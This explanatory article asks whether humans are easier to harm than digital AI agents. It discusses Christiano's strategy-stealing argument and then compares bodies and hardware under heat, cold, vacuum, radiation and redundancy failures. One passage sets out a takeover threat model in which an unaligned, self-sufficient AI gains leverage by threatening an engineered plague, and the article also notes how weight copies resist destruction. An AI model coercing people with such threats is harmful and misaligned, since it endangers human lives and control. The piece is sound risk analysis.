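# Are Humans Easier to Harm than Digital AI Agents?

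## Why the question of human fragility arises

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, human fragility is the idea that people are easier to kill or cripple than AI systems, and that an AI hostile or indifferent to people would therefore have an advantage in a conflict with them. People need air, water, food, a narrow range of temperatures and freedom from lethal disease, and nearly all of them live on one planet. A computer program has none of these needs, and anyone with a copy of it can make another. But the machines that run it need electricity and repair, and people still supply most of both.

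Researchers now usually discuss the idea in the form Paul Christiano gave it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, examined an argument that people could hold their own against a hostile AI if they had their own trustworthy AIs and most of the world's resources. Human fragility was one of eleven ways he thought the argument could fail.

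### What a digital agent consists of

A digital agent is an AI system that pursues tasks by itself and runs as software on computer hardware. Its core is a file of learned numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers through a long and expensive computation over text and other data. The file can then be stored on a disk like any other, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

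The files that hold an AI model's weights are fairly small. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six openly published models, lists final weights of 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest model and 758 gigabytes for the largest. The smallest would fit on a phone and the largest on a portable drive. Kimi K3, a much bigger model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion numbers but takes up only about 1.56 terabytes because its developers store the numbers at low precision. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the full weights on the public site Hugging Face in July 2026, so anyone could download them, modify them and run them locally. Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the weights of their strongest models.

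A stored model file does nothing until a computer loads its numbers, called weights, into the memory of specialised chips. The computer then runs a vast calculation for every token, a word or fragment of a word, that the model produces. If the power fails, this running copy of the model is lost, but the file on the disk remains. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, has published instructions for running Kimi K3. The weights arrive in 96 pieces, and once the server has verified them all, it loads them across 16 chips in two linked machines. In Lambda's test, this one running copy handled 32 requests at the same time and produced about 298 tokens a second in total, or roughly nine for each user.

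One running copy can therefore do the work of many agents. The agents differ in their histories, which consist of the instructions each has received, its actions and their results. These histories are not stored in the weights. NVIDIA (2026), a chip maker that also offers Kimi K3 as a service, tells developers that in any multi-turn conversation their own software must send the model's earlier messages back to it, including its reasoning and tool calls. So an agent halfway through a job consists of a weight file, a running copy, a history, and ordinary software that feeds in the history and carries out the actions. A backup of the weights alone preserves the agent's abilities but not its record of the job so far.

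Running large numbers of agents requires data centres, which are warehouses of chips with their own power supply and cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's chips could run, using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. It concludes that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware's use. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives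 a range of 33 to 171 million agents of the most capable kind at any one time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times over the same year. A digital population of a hundred million would be far smaller than the human population of about eight billion, and its members could be far more alike, since any number of them can run from identical weights.

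### Aligned AI, unaligned AI and principals

An aligned AI is one that tries to do what the people it serves want. Christiano gave nearly this definition to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), and called it, more specifically, "intent alignment". An unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with what people want. Christiano's example was an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. Paperclips are a stock example in this literature and stand for any goal in which people have no place, which an AI could have without hating anybody.

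The definition covers what an AI is trying to do, not how well it does it or whether the people it serves want anything decent. The person or group on whose behalf an AI acts is its principal, as in economics and law. An aligned AI has a principal by definition and loses the source of its instructions if that principal dies, but an AI whose goal is to make paperclips keeps that goal even after everyone who built it is dead.

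### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's argument starts by supposing that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. These starting shares do not guarantee that in the long run at least 99% of the universe's resources, on average, will go to things that humans like. A small party with a better way of growing can overtake a large one, as small firms and small states have often done.

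The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Christiano calls influence flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. In the easiest case, if an unaligned AI can get rich by founding a company, an aligned AI can found the same kind of company and pay the profits to its principal. Most ways of gathering resources are similar, and the humans in the example start with 99 times as much.

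The name comes from game theory. In some two-player games, such as Hex, an extra move can never hurt. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano uses the phrase more loosely, and he does not picture an aligned AI imitating its rival move by move. Both uses rely on symmetry, in that whatever one side can do, the other can do too.

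Christiano took the reasoning behind the 99% from an earlier mathematical post, Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor models the contest as the division of a fixed total among n players. Each player chooses an action, and each player's share depends on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world, X, that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, so if the players trade places, their shares trade places with them and nothing else changes.

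Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows the other players' policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. Taylor proves that the coalition then has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is.

The proof can be illustrated with k = 100, where the unaligned AI controls one player and humans control the other 99. Each of the 99 independently picks its action using the same probabilities as the AI. Because the game is symmetric and all hundred players use the same strategy, each has an expected share of 1/100. The AI can therefore expect 1% of the pie and the humans 99%. If the minority has several players, the majority divides into groups of the minority's size, and each group copies the minority as a whole. The groups need not coordinate with one another. Taylor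 thinks this is a strength, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on secrets shared across the whole majority would be hard to protect.

The theorem guarantees a majority only roughly its proportional share, and sometimes rather less. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players can secure only half of the total. A bigger difficulty, which Taylor raises, is defining what it means to copy a strategy outside a game. What an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. The owner of a port, for example, learns little from watching somebody else run a mine. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but admits that it is not obvious how to interpret a rival's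 behaviour in that form so that anyone could copy it.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* acknowledges this gap, conceding that there "isn't a clean argument for strategy-stealing". Christiano thinks the assumption is plausible enough to serve as a default, and he proposes to look for ways in which it fails. Enough failures would be a reason to drop it. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that "assumption" was misleading, since the real proposal seemed to be that people should work to make the statement true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", and agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Dai also distinguished the claim that humans can win a proportionate share of influence from the claim that the world would turn out well if they did. Human fragility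 bears on both claims, but it weakens the claim about influence first.

### The fourth way it could fail

Christiano thinks the most important failure is that people may never build aligned AI, so they would have no way to copy anyone's strategy. Human fragility is fourth on his list, and it would be a problem even if alignment were solved.

The argument is that AIs aligned with humans will probably want to keep humans alive. People prefer to live, and they may need to be alive to work out what they want and tell their AIs, unless they could be stored safely and revived later. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no humans to protect. It can demand concessions by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. The humans' AIs may be able to engineer the same plague, but the other side has no people to infect, so the majority cannot copy this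 strategy for gaining influence.

The game is no longer symmetric, as Taylor's proof requires, because players who trade places no longer trade outcomes. The humans' share collapses whether they or the unaligned AI release a pathogen, but the AI's share does not. Having 99 times the AI's resources helps the humans only as far as those resources can buy protection from the pathogen. Carrying out the threat would also harm an AI that still depends on people to run its power stations and replace its chips, so the threat is most credible from a self-sufficient AI, one that could survive and grow if every human died.

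Christiano immediately adds that the asymmetry may go the other way, a qualification that later discussion has often overlooked. Values held in machines rely on a great deal of complex infrastructure, and he does not say whether this is a greater or smaller liability than humanity's reliance on ecosystems. The debate has continued since 2019. In 2025, commenters on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply by the programmer Vitalik Buterin to a well-known scenario of AI takeover, argued over whether to armour "the sheep" or hunt down "the wolves".

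Deciding whether humans or digital agents are more vulnerable requires a sense of "vulnerable" that applies to both a person and a data centre. Most of the remaining questions are empirical. How much heat, cold, radiation and poison can human bodies and computer hardware withstand? What does each need from outside, and who supplies it? How hard would it be to kill every person, or to destroy every copy of a digital agent? If some survived, how long would their numbers take to recover?

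People could also make themselves harder to harm. Shelters, filters and stockpiles might protect them on Earth, and settlements in space might put some of them out of reach of any single disaster. But computers can go into space as well, perhaps more easily, and it is unclear whether attack or defence would have the advantage between settlements there. If people remain the easier target, the final question is what an aligned AI must use or concede to keep them alive while it competes with an AI that has nobody to protect, and how much of the 99% in Christiano's figures would be left.

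## What it means to be more vulnerable

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needs a definition of vulnerability that covers both ecosystems and economies. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a system's vulnerability depends on its exposure to a hazard, its sensitivity to that hazard, and its "adaptive capacity", its ability to limit the damage or cope with the consequences. This definition also applies fairly well to people and data centres.

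In a heatwave, a person in a cellar is less exposed than a person in a field. A person in the field who has heart disease is more sensitive than one who doesn't, because the same heat does them more harm. A server that overheats, shuts down and restarts the next morning is sensitive to heat but recovers from it. Adaptive capacity includes recovery as well as preparations such as digging the cellar, but people and software differ most in how they recover.

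The IPCC later separated exposure and hazard from vulnerability, which its *Annex II Glossary* (2022) describes as a "propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", including sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) make a similar division for threats to humanity's survival in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, where they write risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. They explain that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and use "exposure" for the contact between the two.

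Treating exposure as separate from vulnerability is useful in planning, since moving a town off a flood plain and strengthening its houses are different jobs. The 2007 definition, which includes exposure, is better for comparing people with digital agents because location is one of the main differences between them. Under that definition, vulnerability is how much a given hazard is likely to harm something, taking into account its exposure, sensitivity and ability to recover.

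The answer can differ from one hazard to another. A respiratory virus could spread through a data centre without harming a chip, while a power surge that burns out the chips may leave the technicians unhurt. In a formula that multiplies the factors, zero sensitivity means zero risk, however great the exposure. But this covers only direct harm, and the virus could still shut down the data centre by killing the people who repair it. The IPCC calls this kind of chain a cascading impact, and associates such impacts more with the system's vulnerability than with the size of the original hazard.

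Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. They call people's need for regular food, water and air "ontological", meaning that it is part of being human, and they doubt that law or policy can do much about it. Other vulnerabilities exist because nobody built a defence, or because somebody built the system badly, as with the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws in Intel chips. Some are deliberate, such as the back doors that intelligence services keep open in important software. A digital agent's need for electricity is as basic as a person's need for food. But its reliance on human technicians is a product of today's economy, and capable robots could end it, so any current ranking of humans and digital agents by vulnerability may soon be out of date.

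### Levels of harm

Even for a single hazard, whether people or digital agents are more vulnerable depends on what the hazard has to destroy. The IPCC had a similar difficulty with climate change and concluded that no single metric could describe or rank all the key vulnerabilities.

Individual people are more vulnerable than individual digital agents. When a person dies, they are gone for good, along with any memories nobody else has. If someone deletes a running copy of a model, its operator can load the same weights onto other chips, and the agent loses only the history its software had not yet saved, perhaps a few hours of work. However, one broken server may interrupt dozens of agents at once.

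A large population can be more likely to survive than a small one even when each member is in greater danger. Suppose a disaster left each of eight billion people, independently, with a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. About 8,000 people would probably live, and the chance that nobody did would be practically zero. Now suppose a company keeps copies of a model at only three sites, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying the copy at each site. The chance of losing the model entirely is about 73%.

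The example makes humanity look more resilient than it is, because deaths in a real catastrophe are not independent, and 8,000 people scattered singly across the world could not easily find one another. To recover, humanity needs a minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to survive and regrow, whereas a digital population can restart from one file if it has the hardware. An openly published model such as Kimi K3 may also be stored at far more than three sites, since nobody knows how many copies exist.

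The geographic extent of a loss also matters. The IPCC's *Introduction to WGII AR6 Fact Sheets* defines extirpation as the disappearance of a species from an area while it still occurs elsewhere. Losing everyone on one continent would be an extirpation, and people from elsewhere could resettle that continent, whereas losing everyone on Earth would currently be an extinction.

People and digital agents currently share an industrial civilisation, which consists of power grids, mines and factories, and the people or machines that know how to run them. Its collapse would kill many people, but humans lived without electricity for nearly all of their history, while no digital agent can run without it. Digital agents are therefore more vulnerable than humans at the level of civilisation, at least until a self-sufficient AI has its own industry.

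Christiano's argument is about influence over the long-run future, so it matters whether anything survives that will act on a particular set of goals. If an AI's goal is stored in its weights, one intact copy preserves all of it. No single survivor could carry all human values, because they are spread across billions of people who disagree with one another, and across languages, laws and habits that each generation has to learn again.

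An aligned AI has a further weakness at this level, even though its weights are as easy to copy as any other AI's. Once its principals are dead, nobody can correct its mistakes about what they would have wanted.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Spare copies help because an attacker has to destroy every one of them. Suppose copies are kept at n sites, and an attack destroys each site with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys all of them is pⁿ. If p is 0.9 and there are 50 sites, that is about 0.5%. Each extra site removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so enough sites could make the chance of total loss arbitrarily small.

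That conclusion depends on the sites failing independently. Suppose there is also a shared cause, an event or flaw that destroys every site together, with probability c. Either the shared cause occurs and nothing is left, or, with probability 1 − c, it does not occur and the sites face only the ordinary attack. The total probability of losing everything is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If a shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring (c = 0.01) and the other numbers are unchanged, the risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00515, or about 1.5%, which is roughly three times the risk without it.

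| Sites (p = 0.9) | Chance of total loss, no shared cause | Chance of total loss, 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 1.51% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.003% |

With three sites, the shared cause hardly matters because the ordinary attack will probably succeed anyway. With 44 or more, the shared cause is the larger danger, and adding sites helps little because the total risk can never fall below c. The same arithmetic applies to people if each "site" is a community large enough to regrow on its own.

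Engineers call this kind of loss a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied it since the 1970s, because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and diesel generators. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that such a failure requires a shared cause and a "coupling factor", which is whatever allows the cause to reach several components, such as two pumps having the same design or maintenance crew.

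Failures with a shared cause can look different and happen at different times. In one of the NRC's examples, poor control of procedures leads to a wrongly set switch on one valve and could lead to wrongly installed packing on another. An inspector who checked only the second valve's switch would miss the risk from its packing.

People share coupling factors, conditions that can cause many of them to fail together, such as a common biology, atmosphere and food supply. Digital agents share chips, power grids and, most importantly, identical software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) models common-cause failures in the software of digital control systems, where a shared flaw can make two components fail together. An exact copy of such software stored elsewhere protects against a fire, but it has the same flaw as the original.

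Records from American reactors give some idea of how often redundancy fails. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, compare several estimates from different periods since 1980. For components installed in pairs, an estimated 1.7% to 4.7% of failure events disabled both. For groups of eight, an estimated 0.9% of failure events disabled all eight in data from 1980 to 1995, but later estimates are no higher than about 0.02%.

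Even rare shared failures can account for most of the risk. An NRC handbook gives a formula for the chance that three components all fail when a plant needs only one of them to work. It adds the chance that all three fail separately, the chance that one fails separately and the other two fail from a shared cause, and the chance that a single cause disables all three.

Ma and colleagues reproduce a set of estimates, based on data from 1995 to 2005, in which about 98.1% of failure events in groups of three components disabled one component, 1.3% disabled two and 0.6% disabled all three. If each component has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are completely independent, all three would fail one time in a million. The NRC's formula gives about 62 in a million, and 95% of that comes from single causes that disable all three.

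The reactor data also show a weakness in the simpler formula with c, which assumes that a shared cause is as likely to destroy a hundred sites as two. Between 1995 and 2005, both components failed in 25 of 80 common-cause events in pairs. In groups of sixteen, all the components failed in only one of 44 events.

Separation also seems to help. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. A larger and more scattered set of sites may therefore reduce c as well as pⁿ, provided the new sites do not all share the flaws of the old ones.

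These records describe accidents, but an intelligent enemy would look for shared causes on purpose. It would prefer a pathogen that spreads by itself to bombing one town after another if it wanted to kill everyone, and would look for a flaw in the software that all of a model's hosts use if it wanted to destroy every copy. The chance of a successful common-cause attack could therefore be much higher than accident records suggest. There is no comparable record of deliberate attempts from which to estimate it, so the 1% in the example is only an illustration.

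### A file without chips, a people without a culture

Suppose fire and war have destroyed every chip that can run a certain model, and one disk holding its weights survives. The file is undamaged, but no agent is running. The file cannot build a chip or move itself to a new disk before the old one decays, so recovery depends entirely on somebody else.

The IPCC's glossary distinguishes "hard" limits to adaptation, where no action can avoid an intolerable risk, from "soft" limits, where options may exist but are not available now. An intact model file stranded without hardware to run it is at a soft limit. The model is dormant if people or other AIs want it back and can rebuild the hardware in time, but it is effectively destroyed if only its enemies survive. The file should therefore count as a surviving agent only if somebody is likely to be both able and willing to run it.

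Suppose a few thousand people survive a catastrophe on a remote island, and after several generations their descendants have lost writing, science and all memory of the world before. The species has survived and its numbers may recover. Whether humanity's values have survived depends on what we mean by "values". The earlier religions, loyalties and political ideals are gone, but the islanders can still care about things, argue about them and change their minds.

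Liu and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The islanders survived, so the catastrophe did not wipe out intelligent life, but it may have permanently curtailed their potential. If they can rebuild a civilisation and work out what they want from the future, the loss was terrible but not permanent. If an unaligned AI has meanwhile taken everything beyond the island, they may live for thousands of years without any influence over the rest of the universe.

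Christiano's idea of flexible influence supports a fairly generous view of the islanders' values, since he assumes that people do not yet know what they want in the long run. But flexible influence also requires resources, and the islanders have almost none. A model's weights contain much of what it learned in training, whereas a baby does not inherit any of its parents' culture through its genes. Counting survivors could therefore overstate how safe humanity is, and counting intact files could do the same for digital agents.

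## What human bodies and computer hardware can withstand

Human bodies and computer chips both turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and both fail if they cannot get rid of it. A resting person gives off about 100 watts. An NVIDIA H100, one of the most common AI chips, can give off 700 watts from a module small enough to hold in one hand. Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so something that can safely run hotter can shed heat in hotter surroundings. A person's core has to stay near 37°C, while a chip can work at 80°C. This gives the chip a large advantage over a person in hot surroundings, but the building that houses it has a much smaller one.

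### Heat

In air hotter than their skin, people can cool themselves only by sweating, which works badly when the air is humid. Researchers therefore often measure heat stress by the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth and placed in a strong draught. Evaporation cools the cloth in the same way that it cools sweaty skin, and sweating cannot bring skin below this temperature. The wet-bulb temperature equals the air temperature in saturated air, where nothing evaporates, but may be 20°C lower than the air temperature in a desert.

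Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* that people could not survive long at wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C. Skin has to be cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards, and the body normally keeps skin at 35°C or below. Above that wet-bulb temperature, the skin cannot shed heat however much a person sweats, so both skin and core warm up. By the time the skin reaches 37 to 38°C, the core is at a lethal 42 to 43°C, even in fit people who are used to heat.

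Warming a kilogram of human tissue by 1°C takes about 3.5 kilojoules. A 70-kilogram person who produces 100 watts of heat and loses none of it therefore warms by about 1.5°C an hour, and goes from 37°C to 42°C in roughly three and a half hours.

The 35°C limit is generous because, as Sherwood and Huber point out, it applies to a naked person resting in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested it on volunteers in a climate chamber. Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought* reports that 24 people aged 18 to 34 took part. Each swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then pedalled at a very light effort meant to match everyday activities. In some trials the researchers held the air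 at 36, 38 or 40°C and raised the humidity every five minutes. In others they kept the moisture in the air constant and raised the temperature by a degree every five minutes. A trial ended when the volunteer's core temperature, steady until then, began to climb.

Every volunteer's core temperature began to climb before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35°C. This happened at average wet-bulb temperatures of 30.3 to 31.0°C in the humid trials and 25.8 to 27.8°C in the dry ones. The air in the dry trials was hotter and warmed the volunteers' skin much faster. Their sweat evaporated freely, but they sweated no more than they had in humid air. The chamber had little airflow, which slows evaporation, and no sunshine, which would have added heat. Vecellio and colleagues could not say how these two effects would balance out. All the trials took place in Pennsylvania, and people who live in hotter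 climates might tolerate heat better.

A rising core temperature is not immediately fatal, so Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, tested longer exposures to heat. They first found the point at which core temperature began to rise in each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3°C wet-bulb. They then exposed the same people to conditions slightly above and slightly below that point for up to nine hours. At about 33.7°C, core temperature rose continuously and was projected to reach 40.2°C, a level associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. At about 30.9°C, it still rose, but so slowly that it was projected to take more than a day to reach that level. People can therefore tolerate conditions above the threshold only for a limited time, which depends on how far above it the conditions are.

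The same wet-bulb temperature can also be more dangerous in hotter, drier air than in cooler, more humid air. In *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, Cheng, McCahon and colleagues gave young adults in Sydney seven days to acclimatise to heat, then seated them for up to three hours in air with a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. They reached that wet-bulb temperature with humid air at 38°C, drier air at 46°C and even drier air at 54°C. The projected time to heat stroke was about four hours shorter at 54°C than at 38°C.

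Age and sunshine lower the limits further. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* modelled survival limits of 25.8 to 34.1°C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones, depending on the conditions. Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick of the Australian National University (ANU) led a team that applied a similar model to six real heatwaves. According to ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026), all six exceeded the model's survival thresholds without reaching 35°C wet-bulb. In Phoenix in 2023, the wet-bulb temperature peaked at only 24.3°C, while air temperatures reached 46.7°C. The thresholds are for people without shade or cooling, and most Phoenix residents had both.

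AI chips usually slow down automatically when their silicon reaches 80 to 95°C and switch off if it gets much hotter. The air that cools them must be far cooler, because heat passes from the silicon to the air through a paste and a metal heat sink, and each step requires a drop in temperature. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines most data centres follow, recommends supplying servers with air at 18 to 27°C. Many servers can operate with air at 35°C, and some liquid-cooled machines can be cooled with water at about 45°C.

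In dry heat, a person with plenty to drink can work in hotter air than an ordinary air-cooled server can. In Vecellio and colleagues' driest trials, a wet-bulb temperature of 25.8°C corresponds to air at about 50°C, well above most servers' limits. Servers do better in humid heat because they do not rely on sweat, and air at a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C can still cool a chip running at 80°C.

Cooling systems can protect both people and computers from heat. Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning would save most people in a much hotter world, since billions could not afford it and every power failure would endanger lives. Data centres also depend on cooling that can fail. On 19 July 2022, when Britain recorded more than 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at London data centres belonging to Google and Oracle, and both companies switched off equipment to prevent damage.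 Google's site had backup cooling, but the heat caused several units to fail at once (a common-cause failure).

### Cold

Cold is a much greater threat to people than to chips. Doctors diagnose hypothermia when core body temperature falls below 35°C, and below about 28°C the heart is liable to stop. Clothing and shelter allow people to live in Siberia, but wet skin loses heat quickly. Someone who falls into near-freezing water may lose useful movement in their hands within ten minutes and consciousness within about an hour.

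A few people have survived far lower body temperatures. Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish doctor, was trapped under ice in Norway for 80 minutes in 1999. Her heart stopped and her core temperature fell to 13.7°C, but a hospital team warmed her blood outside her body and she recovered. The cold had slowed her brain's use of oxygen enough to protect it. She survived because a helicopter could take her to a hospital, so her case is weak evidence of what a population could endure.

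Transistors leak less current when they are cold, and hobbyists trying to set speed records cool processors with liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Manufacturers usually guarantee commercial chips only down to about 0°C, and industrial ones to −40°C. The parts around the chip tolerate less cold. Water freezes and splits cooling pipes, batteries lose power, and repeated freezing and warming can crack solder joints. A data centre at full load keeps itself warm, so cold mainly endangers one that has lost power. Restarting it is also risky, because moisture condenses on cold circuit boards when warm air reaches them.

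### Thin air and vacuum

People carry very little spare oxygen. At 11 kilometres, where airliners fly, someone who loses their oxygen supply can act sensibly for only about 30 to 60 seconds. In a vacuum, this falls to 10 to 15 seconds. Oxygen leaves the blood through the lungs instead of entering it, and the person passes out when that blood reaches the brain. In 1966 a NASA technician, Jim LeBlanc, lost pressure in his suit inside a vacuum chamber. He fainted after about 14 seconds and recovered when his colleagues let the air back in, but a few more minutes would have killed him.

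Low pressure is dangerous even with an oxygen mask. Above an altitude of about 19 kilometres, water boils at body temperature, so saliva and the moisture in the lungs start to turn to vapour. Nobody can survive there without a pressure suit or a pressurised cabin.

A chip needs no oxygen, and it works in a vacuum if something carries its heat away. *Space-CIM* (2026) notes that an H100 has already trained a small language model in orbit. It also describes cooling as a major obstacle to larger systems, because a vacuum has no air to carry heat off by convection. All the heat must eventually leave as infrared radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre, which is roughly what one H100 draws at full power. Each H100 therefore needs about a square metre of radiator facing empty space, or more if the Sun or the Earth warms the radiator.

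Some other computer parts do need air. In a traditional hard disk, the reading head floats on a thin cushion of gas, and without that gas it would scrape the disk. Fans are useless in a vacuum, so an ordinary data centre would overheat there within minutes, although its chips could work with a different cooling system. Even on a high mountain, the thin air carries away less heat, so operators must supply cooler air or run the servers more slowly.

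### Radiation

Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Doctors measure the dose in gray (Gy), where one gray is one joule absorbed per kilogram. Chip engineers use an older unit, the rad, which is a hundredth of a gray, so one krad (1,000 rads) is 10 Gy.

A radiation dose of about 4.5 Gy received within a day or so kills about half of people within 60 days if they get minimal medical care, according to *Health Impacts from Acute Radiation Exposure* (2003), a report from PNNL, a United States government laboratory. Other estimates for people without treatment are as low as 3 to 4 Gy, and intensive care may raise the figure to 7 or 8 Gy. A dose of 4.5 Gy warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it kills because it breaks DNA, especially in cells that divide often. The bone marrow stops making new blood cells, and over the following weeks people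 die of bleeding or infection.

Radiation can harm chips in two ways, even though they have no DNA or dividing cells. Over time, it traps electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. A single particle can also briefly disturb a circuit and change a stored number or a calculation, even in an undamaged chip.

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on a chip built for AI. The team works at Google, whose Project Suncatcher is a plan for computing in orbit. They put one of Google's Trillium chips and its host server in a proton beam from a cyclotron in California, and ran memory tests, calculations and a complete language-model workload while the beam was on. In the proposed orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium,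 a chip would absorb about 150 rad (1.5 Gy) a year, or 750 rad (7.5 Gy) over a five-year mission. At its highest intensity, the beam could deliver that five-year dose in 45 seconds.

The chip's memory was the most sensitive to accumulated damage, showing irregularities in stress tests after 2 krad (20 Gy), more than four times the dose that kills half of people. The chip kept working in every other test up to the highest dose tried, 15 krad (150 Gy), or 33 times that lethal dose, and the team found no permanent failure due to accumulated dose. The comparison is rough, since only one chip received the full 15 krad and a proton dose in silicon is not quite equivalent to the radiation in PNNL's estimate, but these details are too small to close the gap.

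Errors appeared much earlier. Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a particle that passes through a circuit can leave enough charge to flip one. The effect depends on the bit's place in the number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI models use, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which hardly matters. Flipping the leading bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every later calculation that uses it.

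In the proton beam, the chip silently produced a wrong result about once every 17 rad (0.17 Gy) and had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 44 rad. The host server crashed or rebooted about once every 450 rad because of its processor and about once every 400 rad because of its memory. A proton dose of 4.5 Gy (450 rad), which would kill about half of the people exposed if they went untreated, would therefore cause about 26 silent errors and ten uncorrectable memory errors in one chip, and about two crashes or reboots of its host. The machine should work normally after a restart and a fresh copy of the weights.

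These error rates apply to protons. Gamma rays from nuclear fallout spread their energy more thinly and flip far fewer bits, so the accumulated dose would better predict how chips near the fallout would fare after a nuclear war. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon is a separate hazard that works by driving currents through wires.

At the dose expected in orbit, each chip would make about nine silent errors a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip giving one answer a second would make about one error per three million answers, which they think is probably acceptable. But a cluster of 10,000 such chips would make an error about every six minutes. This could be serious during training, because a wrong number can enter the weights and affect everything the model learns afterwards. The team says the effect on training needs further study.

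Operators can protect against radiation errors with error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each number so that it can detect an error and usually repair it if only one bit has flipped. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends also repeating calculations, saving progress regularly and checking the output, because radiation can corrupt the drivers, operating system and scheduling software as well as the model. Manufacturers also sell chips designed to resist radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. They are slower, more expensive and several generations behind ordinary chips.

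### Salt, dust and failed cooling

The human body withstands many ordinary hazards on Earth better than computer hardware does. People can walk through a rainstorm, swim in the sea and lie on a beach. Skin keeps water and dirt out, while mucus and tiny hairs in the airways trap dust and move it back towards the throat. Rain, seawater or sand might each destroy an unprotected server. Seawater conducts electricity well enough to short-circuit a running circuit board immediately, and the salt it leaves behind keeps corroding the metal after the board has dried.

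Humid air alone can do similar damage more slowly. Dust settles on circuit boards, absorbs moisture and forms a conducting film between contacts that should be separate. It also clogs heat sinks and fans. Some gases corrode copper and silver at concentrations that no person would notice. A common industrial guideline for electronics allows less than about 3 parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide, while safety limits for workers are typically 1 part per million or more. But carbon monoxide and nerve gas kill people and don't damage computers.

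Enclosing the machines removes most of these problems. Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder full of servers off the Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. The servers had run in dry nitrogen, which would suffocate a person, and had failed at about one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land. Microsoft thought the lack of oxygen and moisture had helped, along with the absence of people to bump into things. The sea also cooled the servers, but their power still came from the shore by cable.

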